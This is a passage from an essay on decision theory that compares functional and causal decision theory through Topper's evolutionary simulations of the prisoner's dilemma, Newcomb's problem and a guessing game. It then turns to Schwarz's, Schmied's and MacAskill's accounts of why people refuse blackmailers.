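Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 3, whatever the other player does, and raises the other player's by 6. An FDT follower assumes that any other follower who sees the same signal will choose as she does, so she cooperates if she thinks it more likely than not that her partner is a follower who has also recognised her. The signals are good enough that she cooperates with partners who look like followers and defects against everyone else. In the first generation, followers had an average payoff of 6.8, defectors 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1,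 and the followers then took over the population.

They needed fairly good signals to do so. When followers and defectors are equally common, the rule above requires signals that are right about 64% of the time. In Topper's runs, the followers began to do better than the defectors when signals were right around 65% of the time. At 60% or below, the followers always defected and did no better than the defectors.

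The followers also won after starting as a small minority, but only when there were random changes of type. Without those changes, defectors continued to outnumber them by about nine to one. When the changes were included, followers defected like everyone else until the two groups were about equal in size, and only then began to cooperate. They therefore reached that size by chance rather than by doing better than the defectors.

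The second game was Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. With a predictor who was right 99% of the time and boxes worth 10,000 and 1,000, a one-boxer could expect 9,910 and a two-boxer 1,100, so one-boxers were bound to spread. When Topper randomized the rewards and the predictor's accuracy, followers of FDT quickly dominated in three of six runs.

In the third game, players tried to guess two thirds of the average guess. Topper programmed the CDT followers to leave one another out of their estimates of the average, and FDT followers settled at about 78% of the population. He concedes that this makes the CDT followers rather shallow. A real follower of CDT could expect others like her to guess as she does without thinking that her guess influences theirs.

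The first result depends heavily on agents' ability to recognise each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the signals show an agent's type, and the simulation includes no type that looks like an FDT follower but defects. In a population of followers, such an impostor would average 9.4 a game while the followers averaged 6.7, so it would spread. Gauthier's constrained maximizers are vulnerable to the same kind of impostor. In the second game, the predictor reads the agent's action directly, which makes this deception impossible.

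Topper didn't simulate blackmail, where being misjudged is far more costly. His agents misread one another one time in ten. If blackmailers misread refusers that often, refusers in the original $1,000 game would lose an average of $100,000. FDT followers would then pay, as CDT followers do, and neither group would have an advantage.

Even a simulation of very accurate blackmailers wouldn't settle the dispute, because natural selection depends on each type's total payoff across all situations, including those in which it is never threatened. Schwarz already grants that selfish followers of FDT often do better by that measure.

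### Caring about something besides money

Schwarz has another explanation of how evolution might produce people who refuse blackmailers. Suppose a man is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and the blackmailer than submit. If he follows CDT, he will refuse even after he has been threatened, because refusing gives him what he most wants. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she leaves him alone.

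Concern for others works in the same way in the prisoner's dilemma. In Schwarz's version, two twins each serve one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose that one twin cares about her sister's years in prison as much as her own. If her sister stays silent, they serve two years in total if she also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If her sister confesses, they serve ten years in total whatever she does. So silence is never worse for her, and she need not think of her choice as linked to her sister's.

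A commenter objected that this confuses what people want with how they get it, and that a good theory of choice should work for any goals. The selfish man in the blackmail game still needs advice, and Schwarz's advice to him is to pay. Pride is also less selective than FDT. In the $1,000 game, he has to value his pride at more than $999,000 to refuse, and that pride will also make him refuse a careless blackmailer who threatens everyone, whereas a follower of FDT would pay her.

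If Schwarz is right, though, people can be hard to blackmail even if they have no logical influence on the blackmailer. She learns that the man is proud, perhaps from his past behavior, and acts on that. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise in a world like ours.

### Separating the commitment from the act

Schmied proposes cooperating with one's past self, which preserves nearly all of FDT's advice but drops the claim that refusing is rational. Schmied generalises the victim's wish to bind himself in advance into a "great commitment", a resolve to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to do. Schmied leaves the question of which acts are rational to decision theory, and uses a separate subject, commitment theory, to work out what the great commitment covers and so when people should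 force their future selves to be irrational.

Someone who has made the great commitment pays the driver in the city even though he thinks it a waste of $1,000, because the commitment has made him someone who pays. In Schmied's retelling of Bomb, the chooser reaches for the safe box, finds that he can't betray his past self, and takes the box with the bomb. Schmied compares this to resolving at night to get up early, but leaves open whether anyone could keep such a resolution if it meant dying. Kavka would have doubted that a purely self-interested person could even form it.

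If people can form such resolves, the difficulty about deterrence disappears, because the blackmailer has to expect a refusal but doesn't have to think it rational. But her restraint now has a different explanation. The commitment changes the man, and she responds to him as he now is, much as she would respond to a trustee. A forecaster who studied him before he committed himself would have predicted that he would pay, unless she foresaw the commitment. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has modelled their earlier selves closely enough. It would matter to the artificial agent in Retro Blackmail, because the researcher already has its original code.

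Schmied treats twins and imperfect copies as a separate problem, so commitment theory leaves open whether a choice can influence someone through logic alone. Dai objected that Schmied gives up the word "rational" too early, before anyone has ruled out a more elegant account on which people should always do what is rational. Schmied has some sympathy with this objection, and recommends commitment theory mainly as a way to talk to people who find FDT absurd.

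MacAskill separates the same two questions by suggesting that CDT be applied to anything that can be better or worse, including acts, rules and kinds of character. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may then be the right act, while the right kind of person to be is one who cooperates, if others can tell what kind of person they are dealing with or will meet that person again. He says that similar things are true of blackmail. Lewis had already taken the same view of deterrent intentions.

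On MacAskill's view, a refuser gets credit for every blackmailer who notices what he is like and leaves him alone, but not for the choice of an isolated twin, which none of his traits can affect. Schmied objects that people form their characters with familiar situations in mind, so good character may fail them in a situation they never anticipated, whereas the great commitment would still apply. A man who has never thought about blackmail before the letter comes, and has no settled habit of refusing, can't acquire one in time to affect the blackmailer's forecast. On MacAskill's view, he can then only choose the best act, which is to pay, and a blackmailer who understood him well enough would have known that when she wrote to him.
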